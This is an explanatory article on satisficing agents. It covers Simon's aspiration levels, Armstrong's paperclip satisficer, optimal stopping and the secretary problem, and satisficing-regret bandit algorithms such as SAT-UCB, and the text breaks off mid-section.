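# Satisficing agents: how the level of the target decides whether "good enough" is useful

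## What does it mean for an agent to accept a good-enough outcome?

An agent satisfices when it sets a standard, searches through its options until one meets the standard, and accepts that option without looking for a better one. Someone who needs a hotel room and books the first clean one under $150 has satisficed. Economists and psychologists call the standard an aspiration level. An agent that chooses this way is a satisficer, while a maximizer always picks the option it rates highest.

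Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, set out the idea in 1955 and named it "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956. The term has since spread through economics, statistics, psychology and research on artificial intelligence, and now refers to at least three different rules. These rules sometimes lead to different actions, so it helps to distinguish them before asking whether satisficing is a good idea.

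### The chooser Simon wanted to replace

In the standard model of rational choice, an agent assigns each possible outcome x a utility u(x), a number that is higher for outcomes it likes more. Most actions have more than one possible outcome, so the agent compares actions by their expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an action leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

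The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. For someone whose utility equals the euros won or lost, the bet has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the expected utility drops to 0. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences among such bets meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, even if it never calculates it. One condition is that the agent can compare any two bets and never ranks bets in a circle.

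In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to how much such a chooser has to know. It must put a value on every possible outcome, which leaves no room for unforeseen consequences. It must also rank all outcomes consistently and know what each action will lead to, or at least the probabilities. Simon reported "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or can, perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

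In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon traced his doubt that people maximize to a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The two agencies agreed on their objectives but still quarrelled over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. The managers could not do this because nobody could measure how spending affected results, and because one manager thought of a playground as a green space while the other thought of it as a place where children play together under guidance.

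Chess shows the same difficulty in a setting where everything is well defined. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. He then tried a simpler program on two middle-game positions, looking only for a move that leads to a clearly won position, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. He tested only two positions and counted roughly, but the gap is so large that precision hardly matters.

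### Search and an aspiration level

Simon's replacement has two elements. The first is search: the agent does not start with a list of options and their consequences, so it has to discover them, usually one at a time. The second is the aspiration level, an idea Simon took from the psychology of Kurt Lewin and others. It divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and does away with finer grades. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, condense the basic model into three steps:

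1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until you find the first option that meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If no option has met it within a fixed period, change the aspiration level by some amount and return to step 2.

These steps appealed to Simon because an agent can follow them without knowing how many options remain, how good they are or what resources further search would take. The third step lets the agent recover from a badly chosen standard, but it doesn't specify how much the standard should change.

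When an option's consequences are uncertain, the agent also needs to know what counts as meeting the aspiration level. In Simon's strict 1955 version, the agent first marks off a set of outcomes it would find satisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set, regardless of their probabilities. A chess player does this when checking that a move wins against every reply. An action that passes this test guarantees a satisfactory outcome, but there may be no such action, or several.

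The 1955 paper describes all this without the word "satisficing", which first appeared in a 1956 article in *Psychological Review* about how an organism with very little brainpower could survive. Artinger and colleagues note that many authors, eventually including Simon, came to use the word for any decision method that does not optimize, but they found no such usage in Simon's early writings. That definition is too broad to be of much use, since an agent that picks at random would count as a satisficer.

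### Three rules under one name

In his 1955 paper, Simon anticipated the complaint that a house seller who calls both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still prefer $25,000. One of his replies is that offers often arrive one after another, so the seller must accept or refuse the first before seeing the second. Another is that a two-valued scale of satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation to a finer one, if extra money beyond a certain point adds very little utility. The first reply concerns how the agent searches, and the second concerns what it wants. Each has led to a different reading of satisficing, and writers on AI often use a third.

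Satisficing can be a stopping rule, in which the agent examines options in some order and takes the first that meets its aspiration level. The agent may well prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, but it stops looking before it finds out whether anyone would pay $25,000.

**A flat utility function.** On this reading, a satisficer is a maximizer whose utility function stops rising at the aspiration level. The function can take two forms. In the step form, utility is 1 for any outcome at or above the aspiration level and 0 for anything below. An action's expected utility is then the probability that it reaches the aspiration level, and the agent maximizes that probability. Artinger and colleagues cite a 1968 model by Karl Borch of a decision maker who tries to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible. In the capped form, utility rises up to the aspiration level and is constant above it,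 so the agent gets partial credit for a near miss.

The two forms can lead to different choices. Suppose the aspiration level is 9 and the agent must choose between a sure 8 and a coin toss for 9 or nothing. With a step, the agent takes the coin toss, because only the toss can reach 9. With a cap, it takes the sure 8, because the coin toss is worth only 4.5 on average.

A sharp step describes people's preferences only coarsely, so economists have softened it. Artinger and colleagues describe a model by Diecidue and van de Ven that keeps an ordinary utility function, adds a bonus proportional to the probability of success and subtracts a penalty proportional to the probability of failure. In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) blur the step. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that a blurred step still has only one aspiration level if it differs from a true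 step by at most some margin smaller than one half at every point. If two aspiration levels fitted, the function halfway between them would have to be within that margin of both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain value, even though its utility function has no upper limit. In the post's example, each paperclip adds 1 to the agent's utility, and the agent has an aspiration level of 9. It accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to 9, such as one that gives it a 90% chance of having built ten paperclips (0.9 × 10 = 9).

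This differs from having a flat utility function, although the two sound similar and people often treat them as the same. A test based on readers' replies to Armstrong's post shows the difference. In this test, U is the number of paperclips, the aspiration level is still 9, and the agent chooses between a sure 20 paperclips and a gamble that produces 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and none otherwise. That probability is so small that, for practical purposes, the gamble produces nothing.

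| | Sure 20 paperclips | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number, E[U] | 20 | 10 |
| Average first, then cap: min(E[U], 9) | 9 | 9 |
| Cap first, then average: E[min(U, 9)] | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Probability of at least 9 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An agent that is content with an expected utility of 9 finds both options acceptable. The gamble passes because its one fantastic outcome pulls the average up to 10, and the agent applies the cap only after averaging. An agent with a flat utility function counts the fantastic outcome as 9 paperclips before it averages, so the gamble is worth almost nothing and the agent takes the guaranteed 20 paperclips. The step form leads to the same choice (last row).

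E[min(U, 9)] is never larger than min(E[U], 9). The two are equal when all the possible outcomes lie on the same side of the aspiration level, and the first is smaller when a gamble has possible outcomes on both sides. The distinction therefore makes no difference for an agent that only ever faces sure things, but it matters a great deal for an agent that can find or create long shots.

A plain maximizer would also take the sure 20 here, since 20 is more than 10. If the prize were ten times larger, the gamble's expected utility would rise to 100. The maximizer would then take the gamble, the agent with the flat utility function would still take the sure 20, and Armstrong's agent would still find both acceptable.

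Which option the agent accepts depends on how it judges whether an option is good enough. If it scores options by expected utility, it takes whichever of the two options it examines first. If it follows Simon's strict version, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, it rejects the gamble, which will almost certainly yield nothing.

### Which acceptable option does the agent take?

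Armstrong's agent has no reason to prefer the sure 20 to the gamble, and yet it will do one or the other. One of the replies to the post made the point bluntly: a satisficing agent is not well defined until someone says what it does when it has two ways of reaching its goal. Maximizers can face ties too, but exact ties between best options are rare. An aspiration level creates ties on purpose, and the lower it is, the more there are. (Flat utility functions produce them as well, though only among options that score equally, for instance because all of them are certain to reach the aspiration level.)

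When several options are good enough, the order of search determines which one an agent using the stopping rule chooses. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) includes this order in its definition of satisficing. In its example, an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one who is good enough. Four things describe this employer completely: a function v that scores the candidates, an aspiration level v*, an order of interviews, and a fallback of hiring the last person interviewed if nobody reaches v*.

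Suppose candidates a, b, c and d have scores of −1, −2, 1 and 3, and the aspiration level is 0. The employer turns down a and b, hires c and never meets d, who is better. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that such an employer always behaves like someone with a consistent ranking of the candidates. The ranking puts the acceptable candidates first, in interview order, and then the unacceptable ones in reverse order, which here gives c, d, b, a. Whichever of the four turn up, the employer hires the one who ranks highest.

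So an observer who sees only the choices can't tell a satisficer with a fixed search order from a maximizer with unusual preferences. But the two are different. The ranking that the choices reveal is not the ranking by score, and much of it comes from interviewing the candidates in alphabetical order. If the employer interviews them in the opposite order, the ranking becomes d, c, a, b. An employer who changes the order from week to week has no stable ranking at all. Simon noted a practical consequence in chess, where a player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking for another. Since nobody has a theory of the order in which players consider moves, nobody can predict which mate it will be.

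The choice also depends on what the agent does when no option is good enough. In a Columbia University lecture on the model, the agent then chooses the best option. With only a and b available, an employer following this rule hires a, while Osborne and Rubinstein's employer hires b, who scores lower.

The agent could also break ties by choosing at random among the acceptable options or by taking the cheapest one. Artinger and colleagues mention a model by Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson in which the agent first satisfices and then, if several options remain, maximizes among them. If the agent breaks ties by taking the acceptable option with the highest expected utility, it is a maximizer again whenever anything is acceptable, because the best acceptable option is also the best option overall. Two satisficers with the same aspiration level can therefore behave very differently, depending on how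 they break ties.

### Aspiration levels for several attributes

So far each option has had a single score, which Simon thought was often unrealistic. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no idea how many dollars a better climate is worth. A maximizer needs to know how to make such trade-offs because it needs one overall ranking, but a satisficer can set a separate aspiration level for each attribute and accept any job that meets them all. If Vᵢ is an option's value on attribute i and kᵢ is the aspiration level for that attribute, the option is acceptable when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. Simon applied the same condition to groups, with one aspiration level for each member, so a plan is acceptable when it meets every member's level.

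With a separate aspiration level for each attribute, the agent doesn't have to decide how much of one to trade for another, but strengths can no longer make up for weaknesses. A house hunter with aspiration levels for price, size and location will turn down a house that is slightly too small, even if its price and location are superb, and will then accept one that barely meets all three levels.

Engineers mix the two approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common practice in machine learning, where a developer has several measures of a classifier's performance and no sound way to add them up. The developer maximizes one, say accuracy, and sets aspiration levels for the others, such as the false alarm rate and running time.

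A reply to Armstrong's post proposes a way to combine separate aspiration levels for an agent that wants the expected value of U₁ to exceed N₁ and the expected value of U₂ to exceed N₂. It defines a new utility as the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂, and requires its expected value to be above zero. This is equivalent to the original conditions when outcomes are certain, but stricter under uncertainty. Suppose both aspiration levels are 9, and a coin toss yields either 20 of the first good and none of the second, or the reverse. Each good has an expected value of 10, so the action meets both original conditions. But one of the goods always falls short by 9, so the combined utility is always −9 and the action fails the combined condition. As with the paperclips, the order of operations matters, because the original conditions average each good before comparing it with its aspiration level,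 while the combined condition compares first.

### Too low and too high

An agent whose aspiration level is too low accepts a poor option when it could easily have found a better one. In the extreme case, every action is good enough, including doing nothing, so the agent's action depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule. Researchers call an aspiration level realizable when at least one available option meets it. If the level is too high to be realizable, the agent spends effort searching through every option and then has to lower its standard or resort to its fallback.

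In Osborne and Rubinstein's example with four candidates, a low and a high aspiration level can lead to the same hire. With an aspiration level of −1, the employer hires candidate a, who is interviewed first and scores −1. With an aspiration level of 4 and the interviews in reverse order, the employer rejects d, c and b and again ends up with a.

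## What does an agent gain or lose as it raises its aspiration level?

An agent with a higher aspiration level gets a better option if its search succeeds, but the search takes longer and may fail. Whether raising the level is worthwhile depends on which offers are likely to come and how much the agent loses by waiting for them. If the agent knows both, it can calculate the best level. Simon did this in the appendix to his 1955 paper, though he argued in the main text that people rarely can.

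### Simon's house seller

In the appendix, Simon returns to the house seller. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price, which is an aspiration level for that day's offers. If any offers exceed it, the seller takes the highest; otherwise, the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Offers cost nothing, and the seller knows how likely each price is on each day.

Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers and making the best choices from then on. Turning down $15,000 makes sense only if waiting is worth more than that. But the value of waiting depends on the next day's acceptance price, which depends on the following day's, and so on. Simon therefore assumed a last day on which the seller accepts a price low enough to guarantee a sale, so that the seller can work backward from that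 day.

Demers (2018), in *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems*, gives the numbers for a simple version that Leo Moser solved in 1956. One offer arrives each day, every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the seller can't go back to a refused offer. On the last day the seller takes whatever comes, which is 0.5 on average, so the aspiration level on the day before should be 0.5.

The seller's earlier aspiration levels can be calculated one offer at a time. Suppose the seller can expect A from the offers that remain after today's. With probability A, today's offer is below A, so the seller rejects it and expects A from the rest. Otherwise the seller accepts an offer that averages (1 + A)/2. Before seeing today's offer, the seller can therefore expect A² + (1 − A)(1 + A)/2, or (1 + A²)/2. Repeating this step gives aspiration levels of 0.5, 0.625, 0.695 and 0.742 with one, two,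 three and four offers still to come. A seller who will get ten offers in all should hold out for 0.850 at first and lower that level a little each day.

The idea underlying Simon's appendix is older than the appendix, which Artinger and colleagues call the first model of search under risk. In *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, Ferguson (1989) traces the idea to a lottery puzzle that the English mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A player draws a ticket and may exchange it for another, up to a fixed number of draws. With four tickets worth £1, £2, £3 and £4, a player with one draw wins £2.50 on average. A player with two draws should keep a £3 or £4 ticket and exchange a £1 or £2 ticket, which raises the average to about £3.17. Cayley also worked backward from the last draw.

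### When every offer costs something

Many searches have no fixed last day, but each new offer takes time, money or effort. Suppose offers are again uniform between 0 and 1, each one costs c, and the agent takes the first offer of at least a. An offer meets this aspiration level with probability 1 − a, so the agent needs 1/(1 − a) offers on average. The one it accepts lies somewhere between a and 1 and averages (1 + a)/2. The average net result is therefore

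(1 + a)/2 − c/(1 − a).

Raising a increases the first term at a steady rate, while the cost in the second term grows at an increasing rate. The net result is highest where its derivative, 1/2 − c/(1 − a)², equals zero, so the best level is a = 1 − √(2c). If each offer costs 0.02, that level is 0.8.

| Aspiration level | Average number of offers | Average accepted offer | Average search cost | Net result |
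|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | about −1.0 |
| Above 1 | never stops | none | no limit | no limit to the loss |

At worst, an agent whose aspiration level is too low takes the first offer it sees and nets 0.48, which is 0.32 less than it could have had. Lowering the level further makes no difference, because the agent already accepts every offer.

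There is no limit to how much an agent can lose by setting its aspiration level too high. Each time it halves the distance between that level and 1, it halves its chance of accepting any given offer, which doubles its search cost. The benefit also shrinks with each step. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 improves the accepted offer by 0.05 and adds 0.10 to the cost, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 improves it by 0.025 and adds 0.20. Above 0.96, the agent does worse than if it had no standard, and above about 0.98, it loses money on average.

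This lopsidedness is easier to understand in terms of the share of offers the agent accepts. At the best level, it accepts one offer in five. If it accepts twice as many (a level of 0.6) or half as many (a level of 0.9), it nets 0.75, so a moderate mistake does the same fairly mild damage in both directions. Larger mistakes are lopsided because the agent can accept at most five times the best share, by taking every offer, while its share can easily fall to one in a hundred, one in a million, or zero.

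### Why the best level equals the value of continuing

In the table, the best aspiration level and the net result it produces are both 0.8. An agent that refuses an offer has lost the offer and the fee it paid for it, and it faces the same future as when it began. If V is the average net result of searching from that position, the agent should accept any offer above V and refuse any offer below it. V is therefore both the best aspiration level and the net result the agent can expect from searching, which is why the two figures in the table match. Economists call V the reservation value.

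A textbook chapter on stopping problems, *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, turns this argument into an equation that works for any known distribution of offers X:

E[max(X − V, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which the next offer will beat V, counting zero when it doesn't, and the right side is the cost of seeing that offer. With uniform offers and V = 0.8, the next offer beats V one time in five, and by 0.1 on average when it does. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which equals the cost of seeing the offer.

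The level should stay constant throughout the search because the agent faces the same future after every refusal. An agent that has turned down twenty offers and spent 0.40 should still hold out for 0.8, since the money is gone whatever it does next. Simon's seller lowers the level over time only because fewer offers remain. *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models* also shows that the right to go back to earlier offers is worth nothing here, because an offer that wasn't good enough at first still isn't good enough later.

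The best level changes rather slowly with the cost of search. If seeing an offer costs 0.08 instead of 0.02, the best level drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and if it costs 0.005, the best level rises to 0.9. The cost has to fall to a quarter of its previous value to halve the distance between the best level and 1. If seeing an offer costs 0.5 or more, the agent should take the first offer.

Options often come from sources that differ in how much they cost to explore and how good their options might be. Weitzman proved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) that an agent should still use reservation values, with a separate one for each source. The agent explores the source with the highest reservation value first and stops once its best find exceeds the reservation value of every untried source.

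This can lead to a surprising order of search. Suppose one source yields a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, another yields 2 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and exploring either one reduces the agent's total reward by 0.02. The first has a reservation value of 0.8. For the second, 0.1 × (2 − V) = 0.02, so V = 1.8. The agent should try the second source first, although its average reward is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the second source yields nothing, the agent has lost only 0.02 and can still try the first.

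Caplin, Dean and Martin's *Search and Satisficing* tested whether people search this way. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some effort. In the basic version, the students missed the best amount almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, 17% of the maximum. An agent with the best possible aspiration level will often miss the best option too, so these results don't show that the students chose badly.

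In a second version, the researchers paid students for whichever amount they had selected at a random moment, so the students had a reason to keep their current favorite selected. Most students stopped once they had found an amount above a fixed level, which fits Simon's account of satisficing, but their levels were probably not optimal. The best policy in this version was to lower the level as time passed, because a later choice was less likely to count, and the researchers found no evidence that the students did so. The students' levels also rose with the number of options and the difficulty of the sums. In the simple model, the number of options left doesn't affect the best level, and harder sums should lower it because each option takes more effort to evaluate.

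### The secretary problem

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Unlike the house seller, the employer can't put a number on each option and doesn't know how likely better ones are. The employer can only rank the applicants seen so far, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all the applicants. According to Ferguson, the problem first appeared in print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in February 1960.

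The best policy is to reject the first 37% of applicants and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. In effect, the employer uses the best of the early applicants as an aspiration level. If no later applicant exceeds it, the employer is left with the last applicant.

*Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e* (2026) explains why the policy has two phases. Only an applicant who is the best so far can be the best overall. If the i-th of n applicants is the best so far, the chance that nobody later is better is i/n, which rises as the interviews go on. The chance of success after a rejection falls, because fewer applicants remain. At some point, accepting an applicant who is the best so far becomes the better choice, and it remains so from then on.

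To see where 37% comes from, suppose the employer skips a fraction x of a large pool. If the best applicant comes at a later point t, the employer hires that person only if nobody in between has already beaten the skipped group. This happens when the best of everyone before t was in the skipped group, which has probability x/t. Adding up over all values of t from x to 1 gives

∫ₓ¹ (x/t) dt = −x ln x.

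This is highest at x = 1/e, or about 0.368, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. The chance of success is then also 1/e. It stays close to 37% however large the pool is, even though the employer knows nothing in advance about the applicants, but the employer still fails almost two times out of three.

### Other goals call for shorter searches

In most searches, the second-best option is nearly as good as the best and an agent has to live with whatever it ends up with, so it matters how far the agent falls short. It would matter little if anything less than the best were worthless. *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion* (Todd and Miller, 1999) used the search for a mate to examine goals other than getting the best. It simulated searchers who met up to 100 candidates with values from 1 to 100, skipped some percentage of them, and then took the next one who was better than all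 those skipped. The simulation ran each version on 10,000 random lists of candidates.

| Goal | Best percentage to skip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get the single best candidate | 37% | about a 37% chance |
| Get someone in the top tenth | 14% | an 83% chance |
| Get the highest average value | 9% | an average of nearly 92 |
| Get someone in the top quarter | 7% | over a 92% chance |
| Avoid the bottom quarter | 3% | less than a 1% risk |

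Searchers who skipped 37% of the candidates got an average value of only 81. They got someone in the top tenth 67% of the time and someone in the bottom quarter 9% of the time. They also looked at 74 candidates on average, compared with about 34 for searchers who skipped 10%.

In 37% of cases, the best candidate is among the first 37. No later candidate can then meet the aspiration level, so the searcher is left with the last one, who is no better than average. A quarter of those last candidates are in the bottom quarter, which accounts for the 9%. A searcher who skips only nine candidates sets a lower level and has this problem only 9% of the time.

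A formula confirms the simulations for the goal of a high average. Demers describes Neil Bearden's result that the searcher should skip about √N − 1 of N candidates if their values are uniformly distributed and the searcher can see only whether each one is the best so far. For 100 candidates this is 9, as Todd and Miller found. For 10,000 it is 99, or about 1%. *An Asymptotic Analysis on Generalized Secretary Problem* (2019) argues that the best number to skip grows with the square root of N for most goals, and that the 37% rule is a special case for when only the best candidate will do.

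These searchers never lower their standard, however, which worsens their results. Demers also covers an employer who ranks each applicant against all the earlier ones and wants to hire someone with the lowest average rank, where the best applicant has rank 1. In a large pool, this employer should skip the first 26% of applicants and then accept only someone who is the best so far. After 45%, the employer should also accept the second best so far, after 56% the third best, and so on. The average rank of the person hired is about 3.9, no matter how large the pool. With a single level that never comes down, the average rank is roughly √N for N applicants, or about 100th out of 10,000. So an agent that aims high loses a good part of what it does by refusing to lower its standard as time runs out.

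Todd and Miller found that searchers can also do well without knowing how many candidates there are. Skipping a dozen and then taking the next one who beats them all worked well over a large range of pool sizes. But both this rule and the 37% rule did very badly when candidates could turn the searcher down, unless they rated the searcher very highly. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had this problem when he looked for a second wife after 1611. He considered eleven women. The fourth turned him down because he had kept her waiting too long, and he married the fifth.

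### What the agent must know

In all these problems, the best policy is itself a satisficing rule, though the aspiration level may have to fall over time. Artinger and colleagues note that this is common in research on optimal search. An agent that calculates its best level may really be an optimizer, but once it has the level, it only has to compare each option with it.

Calculating the level takes much more information than using it. Depending on the problem, the agent may need to know:

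- how likely offers of each size are, now and later;
- what each further offer costs, including time and effort;
- how many offers are left, or when it has to stop;
- whether it can go back to an option it has refused, and whether an option can refuse it;
- whether it wants the best option, a high average or protection against a bad result.

An agent does much better when it knows how good offers are likely to be. In a pool of 100 offers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that sees only whether each offer is the best so far can average about 0.905. An agent that sees the actual values and knows their distribution can average about 0.98 using Moser's falling levels. Both look at about a third of the offers on average, so the better result doesn't come from searching longer. Ferguson reports that the same kind of knowledge raises the chance of finding the single best option in a large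 pool from 37% to 58%.

An agent that misjudges the distribution of offers can lose a lot, especially if it is too optimistic. Suppose it sets its aspiration level at 0.8 because it believes that offers are uniform between 0 and 1 and cost 0.02 each. If offers really go up to 1.2, it nets 0.94 instead of the 0.98 it could have had. If they go up to only 0.85, it needs 17 offers on average and nets about 0.49, when a lower level would have netted 0.67. If no offer exceeds 0.8, it will almost certainly search forever.

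Simon pointed out that the house seller needs "virtually complete information" about the likely offers in every later period. A seller without this information has to learn what to expect from the offers that come in. In many other choices, an agent can find out how good an option is only by trying it, sometimes more than once.

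## What does the level cost an agent that must learn which options are good?

Simon's house seller knows what an offer is worth as soon as it arrives, but a doctor comparing treatments or a shop testing prices needs many trials to judge an option, because the result of each trial depends partly on luck. Such an agent must also accept the result of every trial.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The agent has K options, or arms. Each play of arm i yields a random reward, and the agent doesn't know the arm's average reward, μᵢ. Each round, it plays one arm and learns nothing about the others. Without enough exploration it may get stuck with a poor arm, but too much wastes rounds on arms it already has reason to avoid.

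An arm is acceptable if its average reward is at least the aspiration level, S. The agent knows S but must learn which arms meet it. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, tested such agents on four arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0.

### Two ways to count losses

Standard regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with always playing the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average reward and Aₜ is the arm the agent plays in round t, standard regret after T rounds is the expected value of

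R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ_Aₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Satisficing regret counts only the amounts by which the chosen arms fall short of the aspiration level:

R_S(T) = Σ max(S − μ_Aₜ, 0).

If the agent plays the 0.7 arm for 100 rounds with an aspiration level of 0.75, its standard regret is 100 × 0.3 = 30 and its satisficing regret is 100 × 0.05 = 5. Both measures use the arms' true averages, so a run of bad luck on a good arm doesn't increase either one.

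Two distances determine how hard the agent's task is. The exceeding gap, μ* − S, is how far the best arm lies above the level. The satisficing gap is how far the best unacceptable arm lies below it.

| Aspiration level | Acceptable arms | Exceeding gap | Satisficing gap | Most an acceptable arm can lose per round, compared with the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | all four | 0.45 | no arm falls short | 0.4 |
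| 0.75 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1.5 | none (not realizable) | – | 0.5 | – |

The last column shows losses that satisficing regret does not count. With a level of 0.55, the agent has no satisficing regret whatever it does, even if it plays the 0.6 arm for 1,000 rounds and gives up 400 in reward. With a level of 0.75, it may settle on the 0.8 arm and lose 0.2 a round for as long as it runs.

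Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, defined the measure this way because they assume there is "no benefit in overfulfilling" the level. This assumption is reasonable for some tasks. Feng and colleagues give the example of a cloud operator whose target is to answer at least 99% of requests within a time limit, and who doesn't need the configuration with the highest percentage.

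Satisficing regret doesn't measure whether the level is sensible. Lowering the level never increases the regret, whichever arms the agent plays, and a level below every arm makes it zero. Low regret is therefore a good result only if there is an independent reason to want that level.

### Why satisficing regret can stop growing

An agent that wants the best arm can never fully stop exploring. UCB1, a well-known algorithm for such agents, plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. In Michel and colleagues' version, the margin is √(2 log f(t) / n), where n is the number of times the agent has played the arm and f(t) grows slightly faster than the number of rounds t.

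The margin shrinks when the agent plays an arm and slowly grows when it doesn't, so the agent eventually retries every arm. These retries are necessary because an arm's poor early rewards may have been bad luck. They become rarer but never end, and standard regret grows in proportion to log T. No algorithm that starts without knowledge of the rewards can beat this rate on every problem. Some retries are of arms below the aspiration level, so the satisficing regret of such a maximizer keeps growing too.

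A satisficer can avoid this because it compares each arm with a fixed number it already knows. Michel and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple algorithm. The agent plays each arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average so far if that average is at least S, and otherwise it picks an arm at random.

Suppose the level is realizable, with an exceeding gap g above zero, and consider an unacceptable arm that falls short by d. The agent can end up playing this arm in three ways:

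- It plays the arm once at the start.
- It plays the arm when lucky rewards have lifted its average to S or more. After n plays, the chance of such a misleading average is at most exp(−nd²/2). Adding this up over all n gives at most 2/d² plays.
- It picks the arm at random while every average is below S. It then picks the best arm equally often, and the best arm's average can be below S for only about 2/g² of its own plays.

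Each play adds d to the satisficing regret, so the arm adds at most d + 2/d + 2d/g² in total. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the agent's expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, the limit on the total loss for the four arms is about 60 with an aspiration level of 0.75. The 0.7 arm accounts for about 40 of this. Each play of it loses only 0.05, but it is so close to the level that it may look acceptable for up to 800 plays, compared with 89 for the 0.6 arm. With a level of 0.93, the limit rises to about 312, mainly because the best arm exceeds the level by so little that it often looks unacceptable. These are worst-case limits, and actual losses can be much smaller.

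The same agent's standard regret may grow without limit. If it settles on the 0.8 arm at a level of 0.75, its regret grows by another 2,000 over the next 10,000 rounds. A maximizer's standard regret grows only with log T, so in a long enough run the maximizer collects more reward.

The satisficer also can't get constant satisficing regret by testing the arms for a fixed period and then committing to one permanently, because the testing leaves some chance of choosing an unacceptable arm. If that chance is 1% and the arm falls short by 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.0005 a round, but it continues forever. The agent has to keep checking the arm it has accepted and be ready to drop it.

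Satisficing regret can stay constant, contrary to an earlier claim. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, had argued that it must grow at least as fast as log T, as standard regret does. As Michel and colleagues explain, the argument relied on a theorem about agents that play several arms at once and have to identify all the best ones, but a satisficer needs to find only one acceptable arm.

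### When the level may be out of reach

The simple algorithm does badly if no arm meets the level. With a level of 1.5, it soon finds that every arm's average is below the level, and it picks at random forever. The four arms average 0.775, so the agent loses 0.225 a round compared with always playing the best arm, which averages 1.0. A plain maximizer would soon be playing that arm most of the time.

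Michel and colleagues designed SAT-UCB for agents that don't know whether their level is realizable. After playing each arm once, the agent uses the first of these rules that applies:

1. If any arm's average so far is at least S, play one of those arms.
2. If any arm's optimistic estimate is at least S, choose at random among those arms.
3. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, as UCB1 does.

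The second rule tries every arm that might still be acceptable a fair number of times. The third applies once the evidence suggests that no arm is good enough, and makes the agent maximize instead of satisfice. If the level is realizable, SAT-UCB has constant satisficing regret. If it isn't, SAT-UCB's standard regret grows with log T, as UCB1's does. Satisficing regret isn't a useful measure in that case, because with a level of 1.5, for example, it rises by at least 0.5 a round even if the agent always plays the best arm.

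Michel and colleagues tested SAT-UCB on 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Four arms met the aspiration level of 0.8. SAT-UCB soon settled on an acceptable arm and its satisficing regret levelled off, while satisficing regret kept rising for UCB1 and several other algorithms. When they raised the aspiration level to 1, which no arm met, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1 because it explored more at the start, but it caught up in longer runs.

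A variant called SAT-UCB+ skips the second rule and picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate when no average meets the level. It had the lowest satisficing regret in these tests, but Michel and colleagues couldn't prove that its satisficing regret stays constant. A reviewer had found an error in their earlier proof for a nearly identical algorithm.

### The price of a level close to the best arm

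The guarantee for SAT-UCB depends on both gaps. If there are K arms, its satisficing regret is at most of order

K/(satisficing gap) + K/(exceeding gap)².

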